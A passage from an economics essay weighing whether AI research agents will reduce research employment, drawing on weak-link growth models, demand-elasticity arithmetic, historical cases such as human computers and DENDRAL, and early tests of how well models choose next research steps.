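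The argument needs σ to be well below one, and some evidence supports this. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labor overall mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should overstate σ because firms in those studies can also move whole tasks from people to machines. Computing power has grown enormously, but it has become so cheap that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as the formula predicts for σ below one.

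Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines do a group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all labor, worth a third of the economy, infinitely well. Output rises by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues quote 50 percent as Jones's estimate, while Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the journal version of Jones's essay, gives 19 percent. The two figures probably differ only because they use different values of σ. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple,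 so the model predicts modest growth only when σ is low.

The same formula applies to a research project. If execution makes up 80 percent of the cost and agents do it infinitely well, output about doubles at σ = 0.3 and rises fivefold at σ = 0.5, provided people spend the same hours on judgment. If everyone who did execution moves to judgment and does it equally well, judgment increases fivefold, and output at σ = 0.3 rises about tenfold. On this reasoning, a laboratory that buys agents and dismisses its staff gives up most of the benefit. But the assumption that good technicians are equally good at judgment is generous and untested in the model.

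### What the model predicts

Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US data to see what past automation implies for AI. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, but the existing machines had kept improving, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. The weak links, the tasks still done by people, would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

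Their first simulation assumes that AI continues this history. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. Their second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In both cases automation speeds up the production of new ideas, which speeds up automation, but the tasks that people still do slow this loop.

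The least reliable input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had no statistic for this, so they asked Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. In their January 2026 draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machine and human improvement in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The predictions have also changed between versions, with 2040 growth in the fast simulation rising from 9.6 percent in the March draft to 13 percent in slides that Jones showed in May.

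Jones has a simpler historical argument that does not need these estimates. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated part of research by giving scientists better instruments, and apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why it would change that rate when the earlier tools did not. Jones does think AI will change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he expects the change to take decades.

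### Why judgment might stay scarce

A weak-link model does not predict which link will be weak. Jones's remark that people must still decide which matrix to invert describes the present division of labor. It supports a forecast only if there is also reason to expect that machines will be slow to learn to make such decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI does best where it can learn from large amounts of data and fill in the gaps between known examples. Protein structure prediction is such a case, because laboratories had already worked out a great many structures. At the frontier of a field there is often little data, and a scientist has to decide what a strange result means when nobody has seen one like it. That takes judgment, which in their sense includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and seeing analogies.

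They therefore expect AI to help a lot in data-rich biology and in designing candidates for a test, but less in physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from, and in generating questions. Their model separates ordinary scientists from those who are expert at using AI, and science benefits more as the share of experts grows. This would give universities and funders a reason to train more scientists in AI.

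Agrawal and colleagues' model allows larger gains from AI than Jones and Tonetti's. It multiplies the productivities of the research stages, so a team that AI makes ten times better at designing tests becomes ten times more productive overall, even if its questions are no better. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, the gain from better tests has a limit. The choice between the two formulas greatly affects how much research agents could produce without good human judgment, and Agrawal and colleagues do not estimate it from data. They do say that bottlenecks such as experiments and clinical trials may hold back total output for a long time.

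Radiology is an example of a job in which some tasks stayed human after machines took over a central one. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones points out in his slides that there are more radiologists today and that they earn more. He attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans, and suggests that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise the wage for the rest. Hinton's forecast was wrong for the first ten years, but the example doesn't show how much of the growth came from the software, since hospitals might have wanted more scans and radiologists anyway.

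### When cheaper research means more researchers

Even if judgment stays human, the number of researchers can fall, because each project needs fewer hours. Bessen's work on cotton shows that growing demand can more than make up for this. Machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew, so output must have risen more than fiftyfold. Employment in cotton later fell, and he found the same rise and fall in steel and cars.

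Suppose a research project takes 1 unit of human labor, 0.8 for execution and 0.2 for judgment. Wages stay at 1 per unit of labor, and funders pay what the project costs. If the price of a project falls from 1 to p, funders order p^(−ε) times as many projects, where ε is the price elasticity of demand.

Now a new tool lets people do execution in a quarter of the time, about what FORTRAN's users reported for programming. Execution takes 0.8/4 = 0.2 units, judgment still takes 0.2, and the whole project takes 0.4. At an elasticity of 2, funders order 0.4^(−2) = 6.25 times as many projects, and total human labor is 6.25 × 0.4 = 2.5 times the old level.

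If a machine instead does all the execution at a cost of 0.2, the project again costs 0.4 and funders again order 6.25 times as many projects. But each project uses only 0.2 units of human labor, so total human labor is 6.25 × 0.2 = 1.25 times the old level. The table gives the results for three elasticities, with the old level set to 1.

| Price elasticity of demand | Number of projects | Human labor if a tool speeds up execution | Human labor if a machine does all execution |
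|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.95 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the tool creates jobs and the machine destroys them, although the price and the number of projects are the same, because half of the money goes to the machine's owner. Human labor grows with the tool whenever the elasticity is above 1, but with the machine it has to be above about 1.76. FORTRAN was a tool in this sense, since people still wrote the programs, while an agent that writes and runs the code by itself is closer to the machine, so even an accurate precedent can give too hopeful an estimate.

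The case for optimism is stronger for the hours people spend on judgment. These rise from 0.2 units to 1.25, 0.79 and 0.32 at the three elasticities, however the execution gets done. Even when demand is weak and two-thirds of all research labor disappears, people spend 58 percent more hours on judgment than before. The most defensible version of the claim that the old pattern will hold is that demand will rise for people who can choose problems and evaluate results, though it may not for everyone else.

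The machine's price matters too. If it did execution for almost nothing, a project would cost 0.2 times what it did before, and human labor would be 5, 2.24 or 0.45 times its old level, depending on the elasticity of demand. The elasticity needed to keep employment constant would fall back to 1. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues similarly that automation across the economy can be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people take the work without making the product cheap enough to sell much more of it.

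The calculation assumes that every project needs the same 0.2 units of judgment, the extreme weak-link case of σ = 0. Real teams can partly substitute experiments for judgment. When experiments are very easy to run, a team can run all twenty variants instead of thinking hard about which one to try next. That would lower the human hours in every row of the table.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for research. It may be high, because an answer to one question usually raises others, and no field has run out of questions the way people eventually had enough clothes. But governments and foundations pay for much of research, and many of them set a budget first. A funder who spends the same total whatever a project costs has an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, the tool in the calculation leaves employment unchanged, while the machine cuts it in half because half of the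 fixed budget now pays for machines.

Any new jobs may also appear in other industries. Autor and Salomons studied four decades of industry data from several countries and found that automation reduced employment in the industries where it originated. Job gains in industries that bought the cheaper products, and from higher spending across the economy, made up for those losses. They measured automation by productivity growth shared by many countries, which also captures improvements other than machines replacing people. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that growth in total employment protects the workers whose tasks machines took over. For example, cheap genomics could create jobs in hospitals and drug companies while genetics departments shrink.

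### The Kinect experiment

The precedents in the previous section lack a clean comparison, because good tools tend to arrive with money and enthusiasm. Microsoft accidentally came closer to an experiment in November 2010, when it released the Kinect, a sensor for its Xbox console that cost about $150 and tracked a player's body with a depth camera. Within about a week, outside programmers had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Researchers could now buy motion sensing in a shop, whereas before it had required expensive equipment or special expertise.

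Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the Kinect's unexpected adoption as a research instrument to study how automation changes research in computer science and electrical engineering. Neither Microsoft nor researchers had planned for this use, so researchers could not have changed their work in advance. The study follows people who had published on motion sensing before the Kinect and people who had not. It measures what they worked on using topic modelling, which sorts papers by the words they tend to share, and traditional measures drawn from publication records.

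After the Kinect arrived, researchers produced more ideas, and their topics became more diverse and moved further from their earlier work. This happened among both experienced motion-sensing researchers and newcomers, but the change was larger among the newcomers. Optimists would predict this result, since a machine took over a step of execution and people used the time and money they saved to ask different questions. The shift in topics is some evidence that choosing problems becomes more valuable when execution takes less time and money.

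The study measured ideas and topics, so it doesn't show whether laboratories hired anyone. The effect was larger among newcomers, and some specialists had spent years learning to do what a $150 device now did for anyone. By the reasoning of Autor and Thompson, this should lower the pay for that skill. The Kinect could only track bodies and couldn't suggest what to do with the tracking, so the study also doesn't show how researchers would respond to a tool that proposed questions as well.

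### The occupation that disappeared

Critics can fairly object that compilers, sequencers and screening robots are a biased sample, because people remember them as tools of professions that still exist. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who did long calculations by hand or with desk machines for astronomers, engineers and armies. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government started in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, employed about 450 human computers at its peak. Aircraft researchers at Langley in Virginia relied on groups of women who turned wind-tunnel readings into usable numbers. Electronic machines did the same arithmetic far faster, and within a few decades the occupation was gone.

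Demand for calculation was extremely elastic, and the world does vastly more arithmetic now than in 1940. This growth didn't save the jobs of human computers, because machines did all of their work. In the terms of the calculation above, the judgment share of that work was close to zero, so even very elastic demand left them almost no hours. Jones and Tonetti name other once-common occupations, such as elevator operators, typists and travel agents, whose tasks software and simple machines now mostly handle.

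Some human computers moved on to new work. Six of the women who calculated artillery tables for the US Army became the first programmers of ENIAC, the Army's electronic computer. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers at Langley, became a FORTRAN programmer. These cases are famous, but nobody knows how typical they were. The mathematicians and engineers who had decided what to calculate did well, because they could now get many more calculations done.

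Defenders of the old pattern can reply that automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. Bessen found that only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. This is evidence against the suspicion that automation has eliminated many occupations people have since forgotten, at least among those large enough for the census to list. But an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers and still be listed, so the count is a poor measure of how many jobs survived.

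Including the human computers makes the pattern look narrower. Automation of research has helped people who exercised judgment and hurt those whose whole job was a step that machines took over. The overall effect on a research field depends on how many of its people are in each group. A laboratory where a few senior scientists direct many assistants who mostly run experiments is more exposed than one where everyone does some of both.

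### Weak links that machines learn to do

The more serious objection is that a weak link protects people only while no machine can do it. Jones and Tonetti accept this. In their model, when machines can do every task, growth explodes and people's share of income falls to zero. In his slides, Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because AI will do all of the job. Imas makes the same distinction in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, where an office worker becomes more valuable if AI takes the routine tasks and leaves time for better ideas, but loses the job if AI takes every task. Both sides therefore agree that workers lose out once AI can do their whole job, but disagree about when that will happen and to whom.

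*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts that the tasks people still do will limit growth as long as people do them. It disputes the assumption that machines will keep taking over tasks at the historical rate, about 2 percent of the remaining ones each year. That rate comes from machines that each did one thing. AI systems whose learning carries over between tasks are only about ten years old, and the data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. If machines soon do the remaining human tasks, the value of σ will no longer matter to workers, because the weak links will be things like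 energy supply.

The post then predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of Jones and Tonetti's hardest example tasks that growth requires. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. This is a bold forecast about robots, and the evidence for it is thin, mainly a few demonstrations of dexterity. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones notes that the transition to them is still under way more than twenty years after driverless cars crossed a desert course in a 2005 race.

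Jones and Tonetti use a single automation process for ideas and goods because, in their model, the economy produces ideas out of the same output as everything else. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means the model does not forecast research separately. The weak links that hold back its growth forecast are largely tasks like nursing, wiring and teaching small children. Those tasks could keep growth close to 2 percent for decades even if agents learned to choose research problems and evaluate results in ten years. A forecast of slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence that research jobs are safe.

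The optimists' remaining claim is that judgment is hard for machines, and they have less support for it than their models suggest. Agrawal and colleagues assume it will stay true for about ten years because AI struggles where data are scarce. That reason is plausible for interpreting a strange result in a new field. It is less plausible for routine decisions about what to try next, which researchers make every day and agents now record in great numbers as they work. Machines may learn some parts of judgment much sooner than others, and each part they learn removes hours from the 0.2 units on which the calculation of human employment depends.

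## The case that agents break the pattern

People who think AI research agents will break the old pattern usually accept that earlier tools left researchers with plenty to do. They argue that this happened for a reason that may not apply to agents. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The number of researchers could grow after automation only because machines could not do some necessary task.
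2. For compilers, sequencers and screening robots, that task was judgment.
3. Agents can acquire judgment.
4. Agents can also acquire the new tasks that automation creates, such as checking the agents' own work.
5. The precedents therefore give no reason to expect the number of researchers to grow again.

This conclusion does not imply job losses. Research employment might still grow, for example if governments decide to pay for it, but predicting growth would require evidence other than the history of compilers.

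Few people dispute premise 1. Demand for arithmetic soared after 1940, but human computers still lost their occupation because machines did all of the work. Premise 2 is too simple, since the study of synthetic biology laboratories found that much of the work around new robots was routine. This does little to help the optimists, because an agent can probably learn to standardize data formats sooner than it can learn judgment, although it can't do physical chores such as cleaning a dripping robot.

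Zhang denies that agents can acquire judgment (premise 3), at least in the social sciences. Zhang rates research tasks by how far explicit rules can capture them and by how much they need tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. Running an analysis follows rules and needs little tacit knowledge, so Zhang would delegate it. Generating theory is the reverse. An agent can search everything published on residential segregation, but Zhang thinks it can't tell whether the leading scholars are tired of a particular angle, because people learn that from years of conference conversations and rejected papers. This is a good reason to expect agents to lag in this kind of judgment, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent limit, since a model could learn some of that knowledge from referee reports and correspondence. Agrawal and colleagues deny the premise only for the next ten years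 or so.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly denies that agents will take over the new tasks (premise 4). He writes that assembly language, compiled languages, operating systems and the web each made an older kind of programming obsolete, and each time the number of programmers grew. He supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold, which would require twice as many programmers. If the price of software fell in step with productivity, this growth would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.3. That figure is plausible, but O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold growth rather than estimating it. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes the broader historical point that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones, creating jobs that nobody had in 1950, such as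 digital media marketing and dance therapy.

One of O'Reilly's examples of a new job shows why premise 4 is hard to dismiss. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, assigns engineers to each customer to turn the customer's business processes into an agent. O'Reilly adds that AI may eventually be able to do this on its own. At Anthropic, AI has already begun to take on some of the work that automation created for people. When its AI model, Claude, started writing most of the company's code, Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck. Claude now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people to catch.

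### Working across the stages of a project

People who think agents break the pattern point to three differences between agents and earlier tools. One is that agents can carry a project from stage to stage, and Zhang's four waves of automation in social science illustrate this change.

| Period | What software took over | Examples | What researchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s–1990s | Computation | Statistics packages such as SPSS and Stata | Reasoning and interpretation |
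| 2000s | Data collection | Web scraping, online surveys | Study design and interpretation |
| 2010s | Text analysis | Programs that sort documents by topic | Theory and framing |
| Since 2024 | Reasoning in many steps | AI agents | Open question |

In each of the first three waves, researchers handed over one rule-based task. For example, a statistics package estimated the model a researcher had chosen, and the researcher then interpreted the estimate and used it in the next stage.

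Zhang's own system, scholar-skill, also carries the work from one step to the next. It adds 26 specialised skills to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and runs through 18 phases, from a rough idea to a paper ready for a journal. Near the end, several agents act as peer reviewers. If one of them asks for another statistical check, a different agent writes the code, runs it and adds the result to the paper. When the data are already available, the system leaves the researcher only tasks such as collecting new data or asking an ethics board for permission.

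This also bears on premise 4. Part of the new work in the synthetic biology laboratories was preparing one stage's data for the next, and a system that keeps track of the whole project can do much of that preparation itself.

Zhang says scholar-skill is not an autonomous researcher. It proposes questions, designs and drafts, which the researcher has to evaluate and choose from. But a researcher can accept the first suggestion unread, which Zhang calls the most problematic form of "vibe researching", and then the system has made the choice. How much judgment people exercise therefore depends partly on their habits and deadlines, whereas users of a DNA sequencer had to make such choices themselves.

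### Filling in what a request leaves open

A compiler starts from a complete specification. The six FORTRAN statements in Backus's example determined the right answer for any thousand pairs of numbers. The compiler chose how to arrange the calculation inside the machine, but every acceptable arrangement gave the same answer and only the speed differed. The user therefore did not need to know which arrangement it chose.

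A request to an agent usually leaves the answer open. Suppose the drug team asks an agent why so many wells at the edges of the plates glow. The agent has to decide what to suspect (evaporation, the dye or the plate reader), which wells to rerun, and how many reruns are enough. Two capable agents could run different experiments and reach different conclusions. Because the agent is choosing next steps and evaluating results, a person who makes a vague request delegates judgment as well as execution, perhaps without noticing.

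An incident at Anthropic shows that an agent may need little instruction. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs that were training AI models. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic concludes that people still supply the goal in its engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. This was a favourable case because anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. An agent that chose a poor method for a question in sociology might never get such a clear signal.

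Aaron Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, finds the comparison with compilers misleading for another reason. Major compilers have bugs too, he writes, but engineers can trace a reported bug to the faulty code, fix it and add a test to catch it if it returns. Nobody can yet find the weights in a language model that caused a particular mistake and correct them. Programmers can therefore trust a compiler enough to stop reading its output, which they can't safely do with an agent. This supports the optimists for now, because people have to check the work of unreliable agents. The support will weaken if agents become reliable or if other agents become good at checking them.

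### Improving at many tasks at once

Earlier tools left other jobs for the people they displaced. A technician who had read DNA sequences from X-ray film could learn to run the sequencing machine or handle its data, because the machine did neither job. If one general-purpose system is improving at all the jobs a displaced worker might move to, the new job may be automated before the worker finishes retraining.

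Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepts that past automation moved people into new work, but gives four reasons to expect AI to differ. First, AI improves within months, while schools and labor markets take decades to adapt. Second, it covers thinking in general, so someone who leaves finance will face the same competition in consulting, law, management, and most newly invented jobs. Third, it is moving from weaker to stronger performance within each field, which could leave people with less of certain general abilities behind in every occupation. Fourth, companies find the gaps in what it can do and train them away. Early image generators drew hands badly, and many people took this for an inherent limit until targeted training fixed it.

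This argument combines a claim about breadth with a claim about speed, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) test both in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They wanted to know whether AI takes over work in "crashing waves", going from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, or in a "rising tide", improving gradually at many tasks. They drew 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60 percent of answers met that standard.

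Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long, and that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, which they treat as an upper bound, models will do most such tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

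The breadth claim therefore holds up well, but the speed claim needs qualifying, because several years of steady improvement give people and governments some warning. A doctorate takes about as long, though, and a student who sees automation coming still needs a field that agents won't automate.

The study covered ordinary office work, so it is limited evidence about research. Mertens and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which AI would save less than a tenth of the time, so the sample favours AI. They also note that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer in software and research. When the fall is that steep, a new model can go fairly suddenly from failing at a week's project to completing it, so researchers may get less warning than office workers.

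### Employment when agents take most of the judgment

Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. To keep the same number of people working this way, customers would have to want ten times as much of the product. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg notes that the Jevons effect takes time, because employers have to find the new demand and workers have to retrain.

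The hopeful version also depends on people continuing to do the remaining 10 percent. In the previous section's example, a research project once took 1 unit of human labor, and then a machine took over all the execution at a cost of 0.2, leaving people 0.2 units of judgment. If an agent now does nine tenths of that judgment too, and the machine cost stays at 0.2, each project takes 0.02 units of human labor and costs 0.22. At a price elasticity of 2, funders order 0.22^(−2) = 20.7 times as many projects as they originally did, so total human labor is 20.7 × 0.02 = 0.41 times its original level.

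| Price elasticity of demand | Number of projects with the agent | Human labor if a machine does all execution | Human labor if an agent also does nine tenths of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

At an elasticity of 2, the world gets more than twenty times as much research but employs fewer than half as many people to do it. Employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 2.6. When the machine did only execution, the hours that people spend on judgment rose at all three elasticities. Now they rise only if the elasticity is above about 1.5, and at 0.5 they fall by almost four fifths. The optimists' safest claim was that demand will grow for people who choose problems and evaluate results, and it fails here unless demand for research is quite elastic.

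Optimists can reply that machines will get cheaper. If the agent's work cost 0.02 instead of 0.2, a project would cost 0.04, and human labor would be 12.5, 2.5 or 0.1 times its old level at elasticities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. People would still be needed in this case, because all the cheap machine work requires a little human judgment. But the increase at an elasticity of 2 depends on funders ordering 625 times as many projects, and on agents that have learned nine tenths of judgment never learning the rest. If they did learn it, human labor would fall to zero however cheap research became and however much of it funders wanted.

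### Anthropic's two readings of its own data

Anthropic offers two readings of its experience, which differ on whether the last part of judgment stays human. In the conservative reading, Claude never develops good research taste. People spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. If direction-setting were 5 percent, each person could steer twenty times as much work as before. Anthropic already sees signs of this, because its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. That suggests a growing need for people who can choose among them, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it would hire more such people.

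In the less conservative reading, research taste is one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. Anthropic points out that models learned to explain why a joke is funny and to solve linguistic riddles, and it cites an early test in which they got better at suggesting the next step in an investigation. The comparison with jokes is suggestive but one-sided, because it leaves out the skills that people expected models to have by now and that they still lack. Anthropic also calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems.

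Anthropic also argues that AI research may need less judgment than researchers like to think. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a laboratory with mediocre research taste could advance quickly by running many experiments, and people would do a smaller share of each project even if agents never developed good taste. This argument is more convincing for AI than for medicine, where seeing what breaks may take a clinical trial. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both readings, although it also says in the document that a verifiable slowdown of AI development would probably be good.

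### DENDRAL and Adam

Machines exercised judgment within narrow domains long before language models, so if machine judgment alone broke the pattern, the break should already be visible. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, begins with DENDRAL, a program that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started at Stanford in 1965. Lederberg was working on the search for life on other planets and wondered who would interpret the readings if NASA sent a mass spectrometer to Mars. The instrument breaks molecules into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. A chemist then has to work out which molecule would break up that way, and there are too many possible structures for anyone to keep in mind.

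DENDRAL searched through those structures and proposed ones consistent with the measurements. It used rules from chemists, including Carl Djerassi, about which bonds are possible and how molecules tend to break. A later version, Meta-DENDRAL, learned new rules from data. The program therefore did part of what a chemist would have called interpretation, but people still decided which substances to analyse and what to do with the answer.

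The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University described in 2009, went further. It proposed hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do, designed experiments to test them and ran the experiments with laboratory robots. Human scientists later confirmed its conclusions. Adam exercised some of each part of judgment, because it chose narrow questions, decided on next steps and drew conclusions from the results. But its builders had chosen yeast, the kind of question and the kinds of experiment the robots could run.

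There is no sign that DENDRAL or Adam reduced the number of chemists or biologists. Optimists can explain this with the survey's main thesis, that each time scientists automate a bottleneck, they find a harder problem behind it. On this view, the two systems took over the easier part of scientific judgment and left the harder part to people.

Pessimists argue that the judgment of these systems did not transfer between fields. Someone had to write down DENDRAL's chemistry rule by rule, and the program was no use to a geologist. By the late 1980s scientific data were growing faster than people could write rules, and several companies that sold such "expert systems" had failed or shrunk. Language models learn about many fields from text, which removes much of this obstacle. But according to the survey, agents still need tools, access to documents and other support specific to their field to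 produce more than plausible prose. DENDRAL and Adam show that a profession can grow while machines exercise judgment within one domain. They offer little guidance about machines whose judgment carries over between domains, and each time, the people who solved the harder problems had no competition from machines.

### How fast bottlenecks give way

Economists who doubt that agents will change employment soon mostly dispute the timing. Jones and Tonetti could accept premises 3 and 4 as a description of the distant future. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes where that future might end if AI can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would slow, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't need. In the long run the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. After FORTRAN, by contrast, people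 were left with the work that everything else needed.

People might still find work by specialising in what they do least badly compared with AI, which economists call comparative advantage. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi quotes Amodei's reply that this logic starts to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even a tiny cost of dealing with people could make employing them not worthwhile. Restrepo expects wages to approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If an agent can evaluate a result for two dollars' worth of computing, a laboratory has little reason to pay a person much more for an equally good evaluation. Many research jobs could then remain but pay too little to justify the training.

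*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models an economy in which AI helps to improve AI software, computer chips and everything else. In the simplest version, automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explosive. That version assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work, so no task can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks would weaken the effect, but they find that automation can offset this if it reaches new tasks fast enough. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in the answer. The paper's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is narrower than it looks from the headline numbers, since in both models the deciding factor is how fast machines learn new tasks.

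Coey gives a reason why that speed might rise. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas make machines and people better at all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. If human judgment is what holds research back, it is also the most valuable thing to automate, and AI companies can direct their training at it. Coey shares the objection that the model's data provide little evidence about recent AI, but he admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

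Incentives alone do not remove a bottleneck. Drug companies had a strong incentive to get more medicines from each research dollar, but after they automated screening they still had to wait years to learn whether a compound helped patients. Training an agent to choose well is similarly difficult when the consequences of its choices take years to appear. Many machine learning experiments give results within hours, so if agents do acquire judgment, they will probably do so in machine learning long before they do in medicine.

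## How well agents choose problems, pick next steps and judge results

Most tests of agents' judgment come from machine learning and other computational fields, where any progress should show up first. Researchers have run fairly direct tests of how well agents pick next steps, a few tests of how well they judge results, and almost none of how well they choose problems.

### Next-step choice

Anthropic cites an early test for its less conservative reading. The test used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed several Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended,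 then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. This judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

With only 129 moments, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 25 points for the 13-point rise. The uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same moments. The improvement is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

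Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's move had room for improvement, so a score above 50 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

As a rough way to combine the two results, suppose that a share w of a researcher's decisions are as poor as the detours and the rest are strong. The model's suggestion would then win 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of the time, which reaches one half when w is about 0.68. Following the model at every step would therefore improve more decisions than it worsened only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were mistakes. If one decision in ten were a mistake, the model would win about 24 percent of the time. This calculation counts every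 win equally, although avoiding one detour may save days. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when its suggestion is better.

Using Claude as the judge is another weakness. The judge saw the end of the session and so knew how the researcher's move turned out, but it had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led because nobody carried it out. Claude may also favour reasoning that resembles its own. The 20 percent figure is some evidence against strong favouritism, since the judge rejected the other four-fifths of Claude's suggestions, but a milder bias could have raised both results.

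*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models on research decisions that AI agents got wrong. For about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in six scientific fields and stepped in when the agents' research judgment went wrong. The paper turns these corrections into 248 cases. In each case, a model reads the project's files as they stood before the correction, then chooses between the agent's original plan and a corrected plan.

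In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of programming problems. The agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model because, according to a project note, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for more suitable problems. An audit later found that the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts the answer from the model's text. Regrading the same outputs showed that 70 of 480 answers were correct.

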